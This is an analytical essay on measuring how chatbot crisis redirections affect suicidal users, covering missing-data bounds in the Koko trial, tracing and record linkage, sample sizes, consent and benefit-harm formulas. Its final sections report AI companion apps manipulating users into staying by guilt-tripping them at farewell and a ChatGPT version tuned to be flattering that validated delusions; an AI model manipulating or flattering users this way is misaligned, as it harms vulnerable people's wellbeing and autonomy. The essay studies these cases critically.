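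Imputation can also mislead when it keeps only one guess per person. Van der Burgt and colleagues imputed a button choice for 390 people who had not made one, generating ten guesses per person and keeping the most frequent. Someone with a 35% chance of clicking would usually be recorded as not clicking, because most of the ten guesses would usually be "exit". Keeping one answer also discards the disagreement among the ten guesses, which is normally used to measure the imputation's uncertainty.

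### The range of possible results in the Koko trial

Worst-case bounds avoid these assumptions by calculating the most extreme results the missing people could have produced. *IL-1 Signal Inhibition In Alcoholic Hepatitis (ISAIAH)*, the protocol for a drug trial, defines its worst case as every missing patient in the control group improving and no missing patient in the treatment group improving. Its researchers expected to lose about 10% of patients. The Koko trial, which tested whether asking about people's doubts made them more likely to use a crisis service, lost almost 59% of its participants.

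| | Barrier-reduction group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 775 | 805 |
| Reported using a service | 159 | 130 |
| Reported not using one | 166 | 197 |
| Never answered | 450 | 478 |
| Rate if no missing person used a service | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Rate if every missing person used one | 78.6% | 75.5% |

The worst case for the intervention combines the lowest rate in its own group with the highest rate in the control group:

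20.5% − 75.5% = −55 percentage points

The best case reverses this:

78.6% − 16.1% ≈ +62 percentage points

The intervention could therefore have reduced the use of crisis services by as much as 55 percentage points or increased it by as much as 62. The width of this range, 117 points, is the sum of the shares of the two groups that did not answer (58.1% and 59.4%), so narrowing it would require more answers or further assumptions. Even this range assumes that the answers received were accurate, and it does not account for chance.

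Jaroszewski and colleagues also compare 20.5% with 16.1% and call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It includes everyone assigned, but it counts all 928 missing people as non-users. This lowers both rates, but it isn't a cautious way to estimate the difference between them, because it assumes that the missing people behaved identically in the two groups. The 4.4-point gain is one of many results that fit the data.

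The extremes are very unlikely. The effect could be −55 only if every missing person in the control group had used a crisis service and no missing person in the other group had. Relying on bounds that allow for these extremes would also lead an evaluator to reject good evidence. With the nine-point difference that Koko found among people who answered, the bounds would include a harmful effect even if 90% of each group had replied.

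Researchers can narrow the range by making more assumptions. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, a 2026 paper, covers the common case where some people disappear for reasons related to the outcome and others for unrelated reasons. Suppose half of Koko's missing users were just like those who answered, perhaps because they had only muted their notifications, while the other half could have had any outcome. The effect would then lie between −23 and +36 points, a range half as wide that still does not show whether the intervention helped.

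### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

A tipping-point analysis calculates how much the missing people would have to differ from those observed to overturn a published result. For the Koko trial, it would identify the rates of service use among missing people that would make the two groups' overall rates equal.

| If this share of missing people in the barrier-reduction group used a service | The effect disappears if this share did in the control group |
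|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 26.9% |
| 40% | 46.5% |
| 48.9% (the same as those who answered) | 55.2% |

In each row, the effect disappears if missing people in the control group were six or seven percentage points more likely to have used a service than missing people in the treatment group. That would reverse the pattern among people who answered, where the control group was nine points less likely to have used one.

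That could have happened, because KokoBot had already pressed the barrier-reduction group about using a service, and those who had not used one may have been especially reluctant to answer another question about it. The missing people in that group would then include unusually many non-users. But almost the same share of each group answered (41.9% and 40.6%). If the pressing had put off many non-users, it must also have encouraged a similar number of other people to reply, which makes a large distortion somewhat less likely.

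The result could lose statistical significance more easily than it could change direction. If no missing person in the barrier-reduction group used a service, as assumed in the intention-to-treat figure, five users among the control group's 478 missing people would be enough to raise the p-value above the usual 5% threshold, and 36 would reverse the direction of the effect. The trial is still a reason to test the intervention again, but a developer should not count on a gain of nine points.

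*Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes a more elaborate version of this analysis, used in the evoke and evoke+ trials. The statisticians added increasing penalties to the missing patients' imputed outcomes until the conclusion changed. A chatbot trial could do the same with distress scores, and should specify the calculation in advance so that nobody can choose the assumptions after seeing the result.

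### Finding a sample of the missing people

Researchers can trace nearly everyone in a random sample of the people who left and use the results to estimate what happened to the rest.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied clinics in Zambia that had lost touch with 28,111 of 165,464 patients. Tracers looked for a random sample of 2,892 of the lost patients by phone and by visiting their communities. They learned whether 2,163 were alive, and about 17% of the lost patients had died. When the researchers weighted these results to represent all the lost patients, estimated two-year mortality rose from 1.9% to 7.0%. The clinics' records had missed most of the deaths because the patients who died had usually stopped attending first.

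People who leave a service do not always come to harm. *Loss to Clinic and Five-Year Mortality among HIV-Infected Antiretroviral Therapy Initiators* found that American HIV patients who had not visited their clinic for a year were only about 1.2 times as likely to die within five years as those who stayed, a difference that could be due to chance. They had probably moved to other clinics. A chatbot company cannot know whether its missing users resemble the Zambian or the American patients until someone looks for them.

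Tracing could have made the Koko result far more informative. Learning what 100 randomly chosen missing people in each group had done would have reduced the uncertainty from 117 points to about 17, with nearly all of the remaining uncertainty due to the small sample. If the researchers had failed to find a quarter of the sample, as in Zambia, the worst-case range would have widened by about 29 points. Koko's anonymity ruled out home visits, but the app could send texts, emails or notifications, so the team could have focused repeated reminders and payments on a small random sample.

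### Designs that lose fewer people

In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see how the conversations affected their suicide risk or use of care. All four work for Crisis Text Line, which receives many of the referrals in question, but their point does not depend on that interest. Several study designs could supply this evidence, though each would lose track of different people.

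An evaluation can randomise the style of response, as in the test suggested earlier, in which only some users receive an offer to keep talking. Each user should keep the same style throughout, because someone who received both on different nights could not show the lasting effect of either. Researchers should count outcomes from the first time the software flags a person, because analysing only later disclosures would omit anyone whom the first reply had taught to keep quiet. Koko assigned users when they signed up, before the software had flagged any of them, because its existing tool for testing features worked that way. This was harmless in Koko's case because the two versions differed only after the first flag.

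In a **staggered rollout**, a company that has already decided to introduce a new reply could divide its users randomly into ten groups and switch one group each week. In the fourth week, 40% of users would have the new reply and 60% the old one, so news coverage or holidays would affect both sets of users alike. Every user would eventually receive the new reply, which makes the design easier to defend. But after ten weeks nobody would still have the old reply for comparison, so the design suits outcomes that appear within days. A company that switched everyone at once would have only a before-and-after comparison, with the same weaknesses as the studies of the antidepressant warning.

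**Consented follow-up.** Users could agree in advance, while calm, to let researchers contact them outside the app. Zuromski and colleagues suggest recruiting adolescents at high risk, for example from a psychiatric ward, and sending them brief surveys several times a day. The surveys would ask about mood, suicidal thoughts and whether they had turned to a parent, a therapist or a chatbot. Participants could also download and share their transcripts. Researchers could then detect when someone switched to a rival product. They could also detect concealment, for example if a teenager told them about suicidal thoughts on the same evening that she told the chatbot she was fine. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and knowing that researchers are checking on them may itself comfort them.

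**Tracked referral links.** Jaroszewski and colleagues recommend that future studies record clicks automatically, as the Dutch trial did, instead of relying on what people report. Since a click is not a call, a helpline could measure contacts more directly by giving each trial group a separate phone number or text code and counting the contacts through each one, without asking callers who they were. This count would still miss people who looked up the usual number, and might include a frequent caller several times.

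Evaluators can find people who never answer a survey by linking to health and death records, a method that has already worked in a large suicide prevention trial.

### What linked records found

*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial. Each week, software searched the records of American health systems for outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire. It randomly assigned them to usual care, an offer of regular check-ins with a care manager, or an offer of online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for suicidal people. The researchers took outcomes from medical records, insurance claims and death certificates, so the results included patients who ignored every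 message.

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reported at least some follow-up for 18,644 of the 18,882 people assigned (98.7%). Over 18 months, 206 people offered skills training harmed themselves, compared with 162 in usual care. The rate of self-harm was 1.29 times as high among people offered training, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Care management made no clear difference. Across all groups, 45 of the 540 cases of self-harm were fatal.

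A company that judged the programmes by engagement would have preferred skills training to care management, even though skills training increased self-harm. Of those offered skills training, 39% actively took part, compared with 31% of those offered care management.

The people who left also differed in their risk of self-harm. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, a summary of the trial, patients who actively declined the offer had the lowest risk, and those who started and stopped within three months had the highest. Those who never replied and those who continued for longer were in between. This does not show that declining protected people or that stopping harmed them, because people in worsening distress may find it hard to keep up with a programme. A chatbot company would see an inactive account whether someone had declined or stopped early, and averaging the two groups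 together could hide one that is in serious danger.

Linkage also has gaps. Someone who attempts suicide and tells nobody leaves no medical record, and Simon and colleagues expected some records to arrive three months or more after the event. In *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy*, a study of young HIV patients in southern Africa, linked records showed that many missing patients had moved to other clinics but could not detect deaths outside health facilities, while tracing found many deaths. *Correcting for Mortality Among Patients Lost to Follow Up on Antiretroviral Therapy* notes that linkage to South Africa's death registry works only for patients with an identity number, and those without one seemed to be slightly sicker. Linkage would likewise miss chatbot users who give no name or a false one.

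### Why rare outcomes need enormous trials

Simon and colleagues planned to recruit 6,500 people per group to detect a fall in suicide attempts from about 4% to 3% over 18 months. A chatbot trial would probably cover a shorter period, in which attempts would be much rarer. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed:

people per group ≈ 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

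Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups, and 10.5 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The outreach trial's planning figure of 3.8% over 18 months works out at roughly 0.2% a month. Suppose a redirection raised the monthly risk from 0.20% to 0.25%:

10.5 × (0.001996 + 0.002494) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 189,000 people per group

The trial would need about 378,000 suicidal users in all. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million users showed signs of suicidal planning in a single week, so a large company could recruit that many. Finding out what happened to them would be much harder. The researchers would expect about 378 attempts in one group and 472 in the other, a difference of 94. Because attempts are so rare, losing track of even 1% of each group could leave out enough of them to reverse the result. That would be 1,890 missing people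 per group, twenty times the difference the researchers were looking for.

Most trials will therefore have to use proxies, more common outcomes that stand in for the rare one. Distress the next day, suicidal thoughts after a month and contact with any source of help are reasonable choices, because a trial of a few thousand people could detect a change in them.

A proxy can predict an outcome well and still be misleading about an intervention's effect. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 redirected users click a helpline button, and 60 of those 100 call. The company enlarges the button and clicks double to 200, but the extra clicks are accidental and the number of callers stays at 60. Clickers are still more likely to call than non-clickers, but the redesign has not increased calls.

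Other proxies are open to interpretation. Ajmani and colleagues counted going to sleep as a good sign, but someone who falls asleep may have decided never to confide in anyone again. Researchers could guard against such errors by combining proxies that fail in different ways, such as a helpline's count of calls and a private survey about distress. They could also link a consenting subset of users to medical records, to see whether the reply that scores better on the proxies also leads to fewer suicide attempts.

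### May a company randomise its reply to someone in crisis?

If experts do not know which of two acceptable replies to suicidal users is better, and both provide a crisis number, a company can assign the replies at random. This exposes users to no more danger than releasing either reply, and it lets the company learn from the result. Companies already give people in crisis very different replies and change them with each new model, usually without asking anyone. Withholding the crisis number from some users to see what happens would be indefensible, and in many cases would break the law in California.

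Simon and colleagues had to make a similar case to ethics committees and federal officials. They argued that their participants were already at high risk, and that the study should be judged by the risk it added. Patients in usual care would receive the same care they would have received without the trial, and the others could ignore the offer of a programme. The committees accepted that the trial involved minimal risk, which allowed the researchers to assign patients without first asking for consent. Patients assigned to a programme were then told about it and could decline. The researchers considered assignment before consent necessary because a trial limited to people who had agreed to outreach could not show the effect of offering it to everyone.

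The committees judged that both programmes added minimal risk, but one of them increased self-harm. This weakens the case for waiving consent. It is also the best argument for running the trial, because the programme taught skills from a proven therapy, and without a comparison group a health system might have offered it to every suicidal patient for years.

A chatbot trial could not copy this form of consent, because a patient can leave an invitation unanswered but a chatbot user has read the reply before she could decline it. Interrupting her with a consent form would give her another reason to leave. Koko relied on terms and conditions that allowed it to share users' posts for research, and Harvard's ethics board approved the analysis of existing data. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how fully apps should inform users about such experiments. Accepting terms at sign-up is a poor substitute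 for asking users clearly, in advance, whether they would take part in research on how the chatbot responds to distress. Those who say no would get the standard reply.

The trial also needs a way to stop early if the intervention is causing harm. Simon and colleagues planned to compare self-harm between the groups three times a year, starting 12 months after enrolment began, and to suspend a programme that was clearly doing harm. A chatbot company could enrol its entire sample within days, before anyone noticed a problem, so it should recruit slowly and have an independent board examine early results from a few thousand people before exposing more.

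### Following someone who chose to leave

A person who closes a chat has not necessarily refused all contact, but a message about it may alarm them. In the outreach trial, some of the people consulted thought repeated invitations were intrusive, while others thought the researchers should try harder because the patients were in danger. The researchers compromised on up to three rounds of invitations and no further contact with anyone who declined. A chatbot trial could adopt the same rule if it treated closing the window and asking to be left alone as separate choices.

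The message itself can cause harm. Someone else could see a notification that mentions suicide, and the woman with the debts may not have told her husband anything. Researchers should use neutral wording, let people choose the channel beforehand, and keep the contact list from the company's marketing staff. Someone should also be available to respond if a person writes back that they are in danger. Since a caring message might help people, both groups should receive the same number of messages.

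Medical records pose a greater privacy risk than surveys, because even a list of participants would reveal who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. For the main analysis, the company could send only names and assigned groups, without transcripts, to an independent research centre that is legally barred from passing them on. The centre would match the names to health and death records and return only the totals for each group. Participants who withdraw should be able to say whether they are refusing further messages, the use of their records, or both. If they refuse both, the researchers should leave them alone and report how many people in each group did so.

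## How should departures be weighed against the harm an intervention prevents?

Suppose the research centre's totals show that a redirection led some people to a crisis line and led others to give up on help. The company would still have to decide whether to keep the redirection. Doctors make similar decisions about drugs that help some patients and harm others, and they have several measures for comparing the benefits with the harms.

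### Medicine's measures

The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many patients must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. The number needed to harm (NNH) is the equivalent for a side effect.

NNT = 1 ÷ (risk of the bad outcome without treatment − risk with it)

NNH = 1 ÷ (risk of the side effect with treatment − risk without it)

Mandell, in *Balancing Treatment Benefits and Adverse Effects*, gives the example of a treatment that lowers the death rate from a disease from 10% to 5%. The difference is 0.05, so 20 people must be treated to prevent one death (an NNT of 20). Mandell also warns that the medical literature usually reports benefits as relative changes and harms as absolute ones, which makes the treatment look better. A chatbot company could do the same. If a new reply raised helpline calls from 2% to 3% of users and departures from 10% to 15%, both would have risen by half,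 but the company could report a 50% rise in calls and a rise of only five percentage points in departures.

Dividing one number by the other gives the likelihood of being helped or harmed:

LHH = NNH ÷ NNT

Andrade works through an invented trial in *Likelihood of Being Helped or Harmed as a Measure of Clinical Outcomes* (2017). The antidepressant venlafaxine helps 70.0% of patients and placebo helps 41.7%, a difference of 28.3 percentage points. In the venlafaxine group, 35.0% stop treatment, compared with 22.2% in the placebo group, a difference of 12.8 points. The ratio of the two differences is 2.2, so about two extra patients get better for each extra patient who stops. In real trials of duloxetine for urinary incontinence, the ratio was about 1.

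In these calculations, the harm is usually patients stopping treatment, so psychiatrists already weigh departures against benefits. But the ratio gives one departure the same weight as one recovery. Mandell points out that a treatment with many more harms than benefits can be worthwhile if the harms are mild and the benefit is survival. Leaving a chatbot can be trivial or disastrous, so an LHH based on departures would be little help in judging whether a redirection was worthwhile.

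Net benefit deals with this by setting an exchange rate between harms and benefits. Vickers and Elkin proposed it for medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The formula is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where n is the number of people and t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, apply it to 100 men who might have prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a dangerous form. A urologist who would perform at most 10 biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and in effect regards missing a cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If every man has a biopsy, the net benefit is 25% − 75% ÷ 9, or 16.7%. A new blood test would reduce the unnecessary biopsies from 75 to 50 but miss three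 cancers, for a net benefit of 16.4%. This urologist should do without the test. One with a threshold of 20% should use it, because the figures would then be 6.3% for biopsying everyone and 9.5% for the test.

Vickers and colleagues accept that the exchange rate is subjective, and recommend plotting net benefit over the range of rates that a reasonable doctor might choose. If one option is best throughout that range, doctors do not have to agree on a rate.

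The same calculation works for the detector in the earlier example, which flagged 1,350 people in crisis and 9,985 others among a million users. The detector does more good than flagging nobody if the benefit of finding one person in crisis outweighs the harm of 7.4 needless redirections. Few people would accept redirecting all million users, which would find the remaining 150 people in crisis but add about 6,600 needless redirections for each of them.

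Net benefit counts every true positive as a gain. That is reasonable for a biopsy, since doctors can treat the cancers they find. But it would also count as a gain a suicidal user whom the detector correctly flags, but who reads a hotline number and gives up on all help.

### A formula for redirection

An evaluator therefore needs a formula in which the same response can help some people in danger and harm others. The one below compares a redirection with some alternative, such as a longer supportive conversation, and counts suicide attempts over the following year:

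attempts prevented = N × p × (u × b + s − d × h)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Users the chatbot flags | 10,000 |
| p | Share of them at real risk | 0.2 |
| u | Further share of those at risk whom the redirection brings to help | 0.04 |
| b | Reduction in risk for each person who reaches help | 0.02 |
| s | Average risk averted because users at risk see fewer unsafe replies | 0.001 |
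| d | Further share of those at risk who leave without finding other help | 0.10 |
| h | Increase in risk for each person who leaves in this way | 0.01 or 0.03 |

With these values, 2,000 of the flagged users are at real risk. The redirection brings 80 of them to help, which prevents 1.6 suicide attempts (80 × 0.02), and avoiding unsafe replies prevents another two. But the redirection also makes 200 people leave without other help. If leaving raises each person's risk by one percentage point, it causes two attempts, and the redirection prevents a net 1.6. If leaving raises the risk by three points, it causes six, and the redirection causes 2.4 more attempts than it prevents.

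The break-even point is the value of h at which the two sides are equal:

break-even h = (u × b + s) ÷ d = 0.0018 ÷ 0.10 = 0.018

So the redirection does more good than harm if leaving raises a person's risk by less than 1.8 percentage points. This figure does not depend on N or p. If the people at risk stayed much the same, a better detector would increase the net benefit or net harm but could not change one into the other. The table shows the effect of changing the other inputs one at a time.

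| Change | Break-even h | Attempts prevented if h is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points | 1.6 |
| Twice as many people reach help (u = 0.08) | 2.6 points | 3.2 |
| Nobody extra reaches help (u = 0) | 1.0 point | 0 |
| Half as many people leave (d = 0.05) | 3.6 points | 2.6 |
| The alternative reply is just as safe (s = 0) | 0.8 points | −0.4 |

The last row matters most for newer chatbots. In the original figures, more than half of the benefit comes from avoiding unsafe replies. If a developer makes the supportive conversation safer, an unchanged redirection can go from preventing attempts to causing them.

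The invented values also need checking against real rates of suicide attempts. The outreach trial's planning figure works out to about 2.5% a year. If chatbot users had a similar risk, a reduction of two percentage points would mean that one contact with a crisis service removed most of the year's risk, which seems optimistic. With a reduction of half a point, the break-even point falls to 1.2 points.

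The same comparison suggests that 1.8 percentage points is a lot of harm. It would raise a yearly risk of 2.5% by nearly three quarters, whereas offering online skills training in the outreach trial raised the rate of self-harm by 29%. Most people offered the training did not take part, though, so the effect on those it harmed could have been much larger. A person who gives up on help during a crisis may also start from a higher risk than the trial's patients did.

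### Which inputs have evidence?

Researchers know most about p, because they can check a detector's flags against clinicians' judgements. They know something about u, b and s, know very little about d, and have no direct evidence about h.

The two helpline trials bear on u, but they disagreed, and neither shows how many people would have found help without any referral.

For b, *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* cites research indicating that crisis lines can reduce callers' risk of attempting suicide, but most studies have only compared callers' distress before and after the call. The evidence is better for some of the care a crisis line might lead to. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists several interventions that reduce repeated self-harm among hospital patients, including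 cognitive behavioural therapy, brief follow-up contacts and safety planning. A referral that leads to such care probably does more good than a single call.

Estimating s requires knowing how often at-risk users receive harmful replies and how often such a reply leads to a suicide attempt. Safety tests provide evidence only on the first. Stamatis and colleagues sent chatbots a published set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.4% for Ash, their own company's product, to 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with GPT-5 at 12%. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models, and the researchers tested them without the ChatGPT app's protections. If 12% of at-risk users received a harmful reply and 1% of those users attempted suicide because of it, s would be 0.0012, close to the invented value. But the prompts were meant to provoke harmful replies, so ordinary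 users would presumably receive fewer of them.

The closest evidence on d is the gap of about five percentage points in early departures in the Dutch trial, but nobody knows how many of the people who left found help elsewhere. No study has measured h, though a randomised trial that traced the people who left could estimate it. Until one does, it is more useful to calculate the break-even point and ask clinicians and former users whether leaving could plausibly do that much harm. The professionals whom Tang and colleagues consulted mostly preferred a referral over having the chatbot handle a crisis alone, which suggests they would put h below the break-even point or s well above zero.

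The formula omits two groups. The first is users who stay but start to conceal their suicidal thoughts. An evaluator could account for them by also subtracting the share who conceal multiplied by the increase in their risk. The second is people whom the chatbot should have redirected but did not. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but likely to fail to refer users to resources. A developer who responded by making the detector more sensitive would increase N, but many of the extra people it flagged would not be in danger.

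### Users who were not in danger

Predicting suicide is very difficult. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. In the studies that followed patients over time to predict suicide, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 5% of those who did not.

Even with these percentages, most flags would be wrong because suicide is rare. Of 100,000 patients like those in the studies, about 700 would die by suicide. An algorithm would flag 315 of them, miss 385 and wrongly flag 4,965 other people, so 6% of its flags would be correct. For self-harm, 17% of flags were correct. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, and the algorithms did no better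 than the questionnaires that clinical guidelines advise against using for this purpose.

Recognising that someone is in crisis now is easier than predicting what they will do next year. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested a crisis detector on 102,471 messages that patients had sent to an American online mental health provider. Only 0.55% of the messages came from someone in a crisis, yet 66% of the detector's alerts were correct. The definition of a crisis also included domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else. In the random sample of Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed six of the 11 that the language model flagged.

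The value of p therefore depends on what "at real risk" means. If it means having suicidal thoughts now, p could be more than half. If it means that the person will attempt suicide within a year unless something changes, p is probably a few per cent. Either definition can work, but the evaluator has to use the same one for every input, because help might lower the risk by tens of percentage points among people who would otherwise make an attempt, but not among everyone with suicidal thoughts.

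A wrong flag did little damage at the online provider because crisis specialists read each alert, usually within a minute, and the patient might never learn of it. The detector also cut the typical wait for a specialist's attention from over nine hours to about ten minutes. A chatbot, however, usually sends its crisis message directly to the user, so a user who is wrongly flagged sees it.

These mistakes need a separate tally:

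needless departures = N × (1 − p) × f

Here f is the additional share of wrongly flagged users who leave because of the redirection. In the example, 8,000 of the 10,000 flagged users are not at risk. If the redirection drives away 5% of them, that is 400 people, or 250 for every suicide attempt it prevents when h is one point. If the precision p were 0.05, the redirection would prevent only 0.4 attempts and drive away 475 people who were not at risk, or nearly 1,200 for each attempt prevented. Precision does not affect whether the redirection does more good than harm to people at risk, but it greatly affects how many other people are redirected for each attempt prevented.

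Most of the 400, like the novelist, would lose little. But a bereaved man who was not suicidal might lose a source of comfort, and some of the 400 will be in danger later, when they may be less willing to confide in a chatbot. If 2% of them became suicidal within a year and their reluctance raised their risk of an attempt by one percentage point, there would be 0.08 extra attempts. That is much smaller than 1.6, but it would grow if people stayed wary for many years.

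Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop using predictions to decide who gets treatment after self-harm, and assess every patient's needs instead. A chatbot could similarly ask a flagged user what is going on before it shows a crisis message, at least when the danger is unclear. The novelist could then explain that she was writing fiction. Some users in real danger might leave when asked, so a developer would have to test the question too.

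### One score, several figures or a limit

Combining benefits and harms into one score would make chatbots easy to compare. *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment* describes one such method, net clinical benefit, which subtracts a treatment's expected harms from its expected benefits, taking patients' preferences into account. For the redirection in the example, the score would depend almost entirely on the weight given to a needless departure. If each one counts as a thousandth of a suicide attempt, the 400 departures reduce the benefit from 1.6 to 1.2. If each counts as a hundredth, the score falls to −2.4. The score is zero when each counts as 1/250 of an attempt, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.

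A developer who decides how sensitive a detector should be accepts some number of needless interruptions for each person at risk it finds. Some people would object to assigning any such weight, because no amount of irritation among novelists interrupted by mistake seems to equal a death, but leaving the number unstated only makes it harder to question.

When people at real risk leave, their departures matter mainly because of what follows, and h already converts those departures into suicide attempts. Adding a separate penalty for each departure would count the same harm twice. Distress and lost willingness to confide need separate measurement, because a person can suffer both without ever attempting suicide.

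The company could avoid choosing weights by publishing the results for attempts, distress, contact with help and needless departures side by side, and letting readers judge for themselves. However, such results often do not clearly favor one option, and the company could draw attention to whichever figure looked best. To prevent this, it would have to name its main outcome before the trial began.

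A third option is to set a limit on excess departures. If clinicians thought that leaving could raise a person's risk by at most three percentage points, the limit under the invented values would be 6% of at-risk users (0.0018 ÷ 0.03). A company could check whether a redirection exceeded this limit within weeks, long before it could detect a change in suicide attempts. But the count would have to exclude people who left for other help, and a company could still meet the limit by making the chatbot harder to leave.

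A panel seems best for publication because it hides the least. The limit would be useful as an alarm, with any reply that exceeded it sent to a fuller trial rather than automatically withdrawn. If a company also publishes a single score, it should show the result for a range of weights, as Vickers and colleagues do. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), they advise recommending a test if it is the best option across all reasonable preferences. The same rule would suit a choice between two replies.

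### Should people at higher risk weigh more?

In the Australian trial of self-help for suicidal thoughts, the people who dropped out had been more unwell at the start than those who stayed. Even if the same is true of people who leave chatbots, their departures shouldn't carry extra weight, because h already reflects their higher risk when it is measured properly.

Suppose that 150 of the 200 people who leave have a yearly risk of 2%, the other 50 have a risk of 10%, and leaving raises each person's risk by a quarter. The increase is half a percentage point for the first group and two and a half points for the second. The average increase is one point, as in the original example, and the 50 people at higher risk account for 1.25 of the two extra attempts. This calculation already includes their higher risk, so giving their attempts extra weight would exaggerate the total.

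The evaluator is more likely to underestimate h than to overestimate it, because people at higher risk are harder to find. If only the milder group answered the follow-up survey, the evaluator would put h at half a point and expect one extra attempt instead of two. It would be better to estimate h separately for each level of risk and to search hardest for the people who had seemed most unwell.

Weighting people by an algorithm's prediction of suicide risk would be a poor substitute. The algorithms in Spittal and colleagues' review rated more than half of the people who later died by suicide as low risk, so the extra weight would go mostly to the wrong people.

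There is also a moral argument for extra weight, that harm matters more when it happens to someone who is already badly off. This argument has little force for deaths, because a death is just as serious when the person had seemed to be at low risk, but it is more persuasive for distress. A message that humiliates someone with nobody else to talk to seems worse than one that equally upsets a person with a supportive family. An evaluator who accepts this argument should publish the result with and without the extra weight.

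### Would this reward chatbots that are hard to leave?

The main objection to counting departures is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to keep users. If regulators treated leaving as a harm, a company could present its ordinary efforts to keep users as suicide prevention.

Some companion apps already discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of the most popular apps by having a language model chat briefly with each one and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps tried to manipulate the user in 37.4% of their replies, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and run by a public benefit corporation, never tried to manipulate the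 user.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. They stayed 63 seconds even when it pretended to grab them by the arm.

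When manipulative replies kept participants talking, curiosity and anger explained much of the extra conversation, and enjoyment explained none of it. In 250 of the conversations that continued after such a reply, about three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving. The participants were paid volunteers, not people in crisis. Even so, a test that counted only departures in the first minute would have rated the manipulative replies as improvements. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a reply that prolongs a conversation may still lead the user to leave the app later.

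Companies can also make a chatbot more engaging without intending to manipulate anyone. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI made ChatGPT riskier for some people by adjusting it to appeal to more people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that one version did best in tests in early 2025 because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too flattering, but managers released it in April, then withdrew it after a backlash. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* confirms that the company looks at usage patterns, along with users' ratings, when it tests a new model on a small number of people. Adding departures after a crisis message to these measures could push a model in the same direction.

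How much a departure should count as harm depends partly on whether staying is good for the user, and the evidence on that is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites studies that link companionship use with greater loneliness on average and with growing dependence in some users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a longitudinal experiment in which heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

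These associations do not prove that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may use chatbots more. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. If that pattern is causal, it is a serious concern for suicidal users, because redirection is meant to lead them to other people.

The formula partly protects against this problem because it counts more than departures. Suppose a clinging reply makes only 2% of people at risk leave without help, compared with 10% for the redirection, but brings only 1% of them to help and averts no unsafe replies. If h is one point, the clinging reply prevents no attempts and the redirection prevents 1.6, even though the clinging reply looks five times better on departures alone.

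If h is three points, the clinging reply causes 0.8 attempts and the redirection causes 2.4. This is reasonable because keeping someone in a conversation is valuable if leaving is so dangerous. But it holds only while the conversation stays safe. If the longer chats exposed people to enough unsafe replies to make s −0.001, the clinging reply would cause 2.8 attempts and be the worse option even with h at three points.

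A simpler answer is to count whether people reach any help, and give no credit for time spent in the product. The woman with the debts would count as a success if she closed the chat and woke her sister, while a man who chatted until dawn and told nobody else would not. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* presents OpenAI's feature as a step towards human connection, and the feature could succeed by this measure even if the user closed ChatGPT as soon as a friend rang. Platformer reports that OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to thank users who say they prefer talking to it over people, and to gently affirm the value of human connection. That might shorten conversations, so a retention measure could count against the training.

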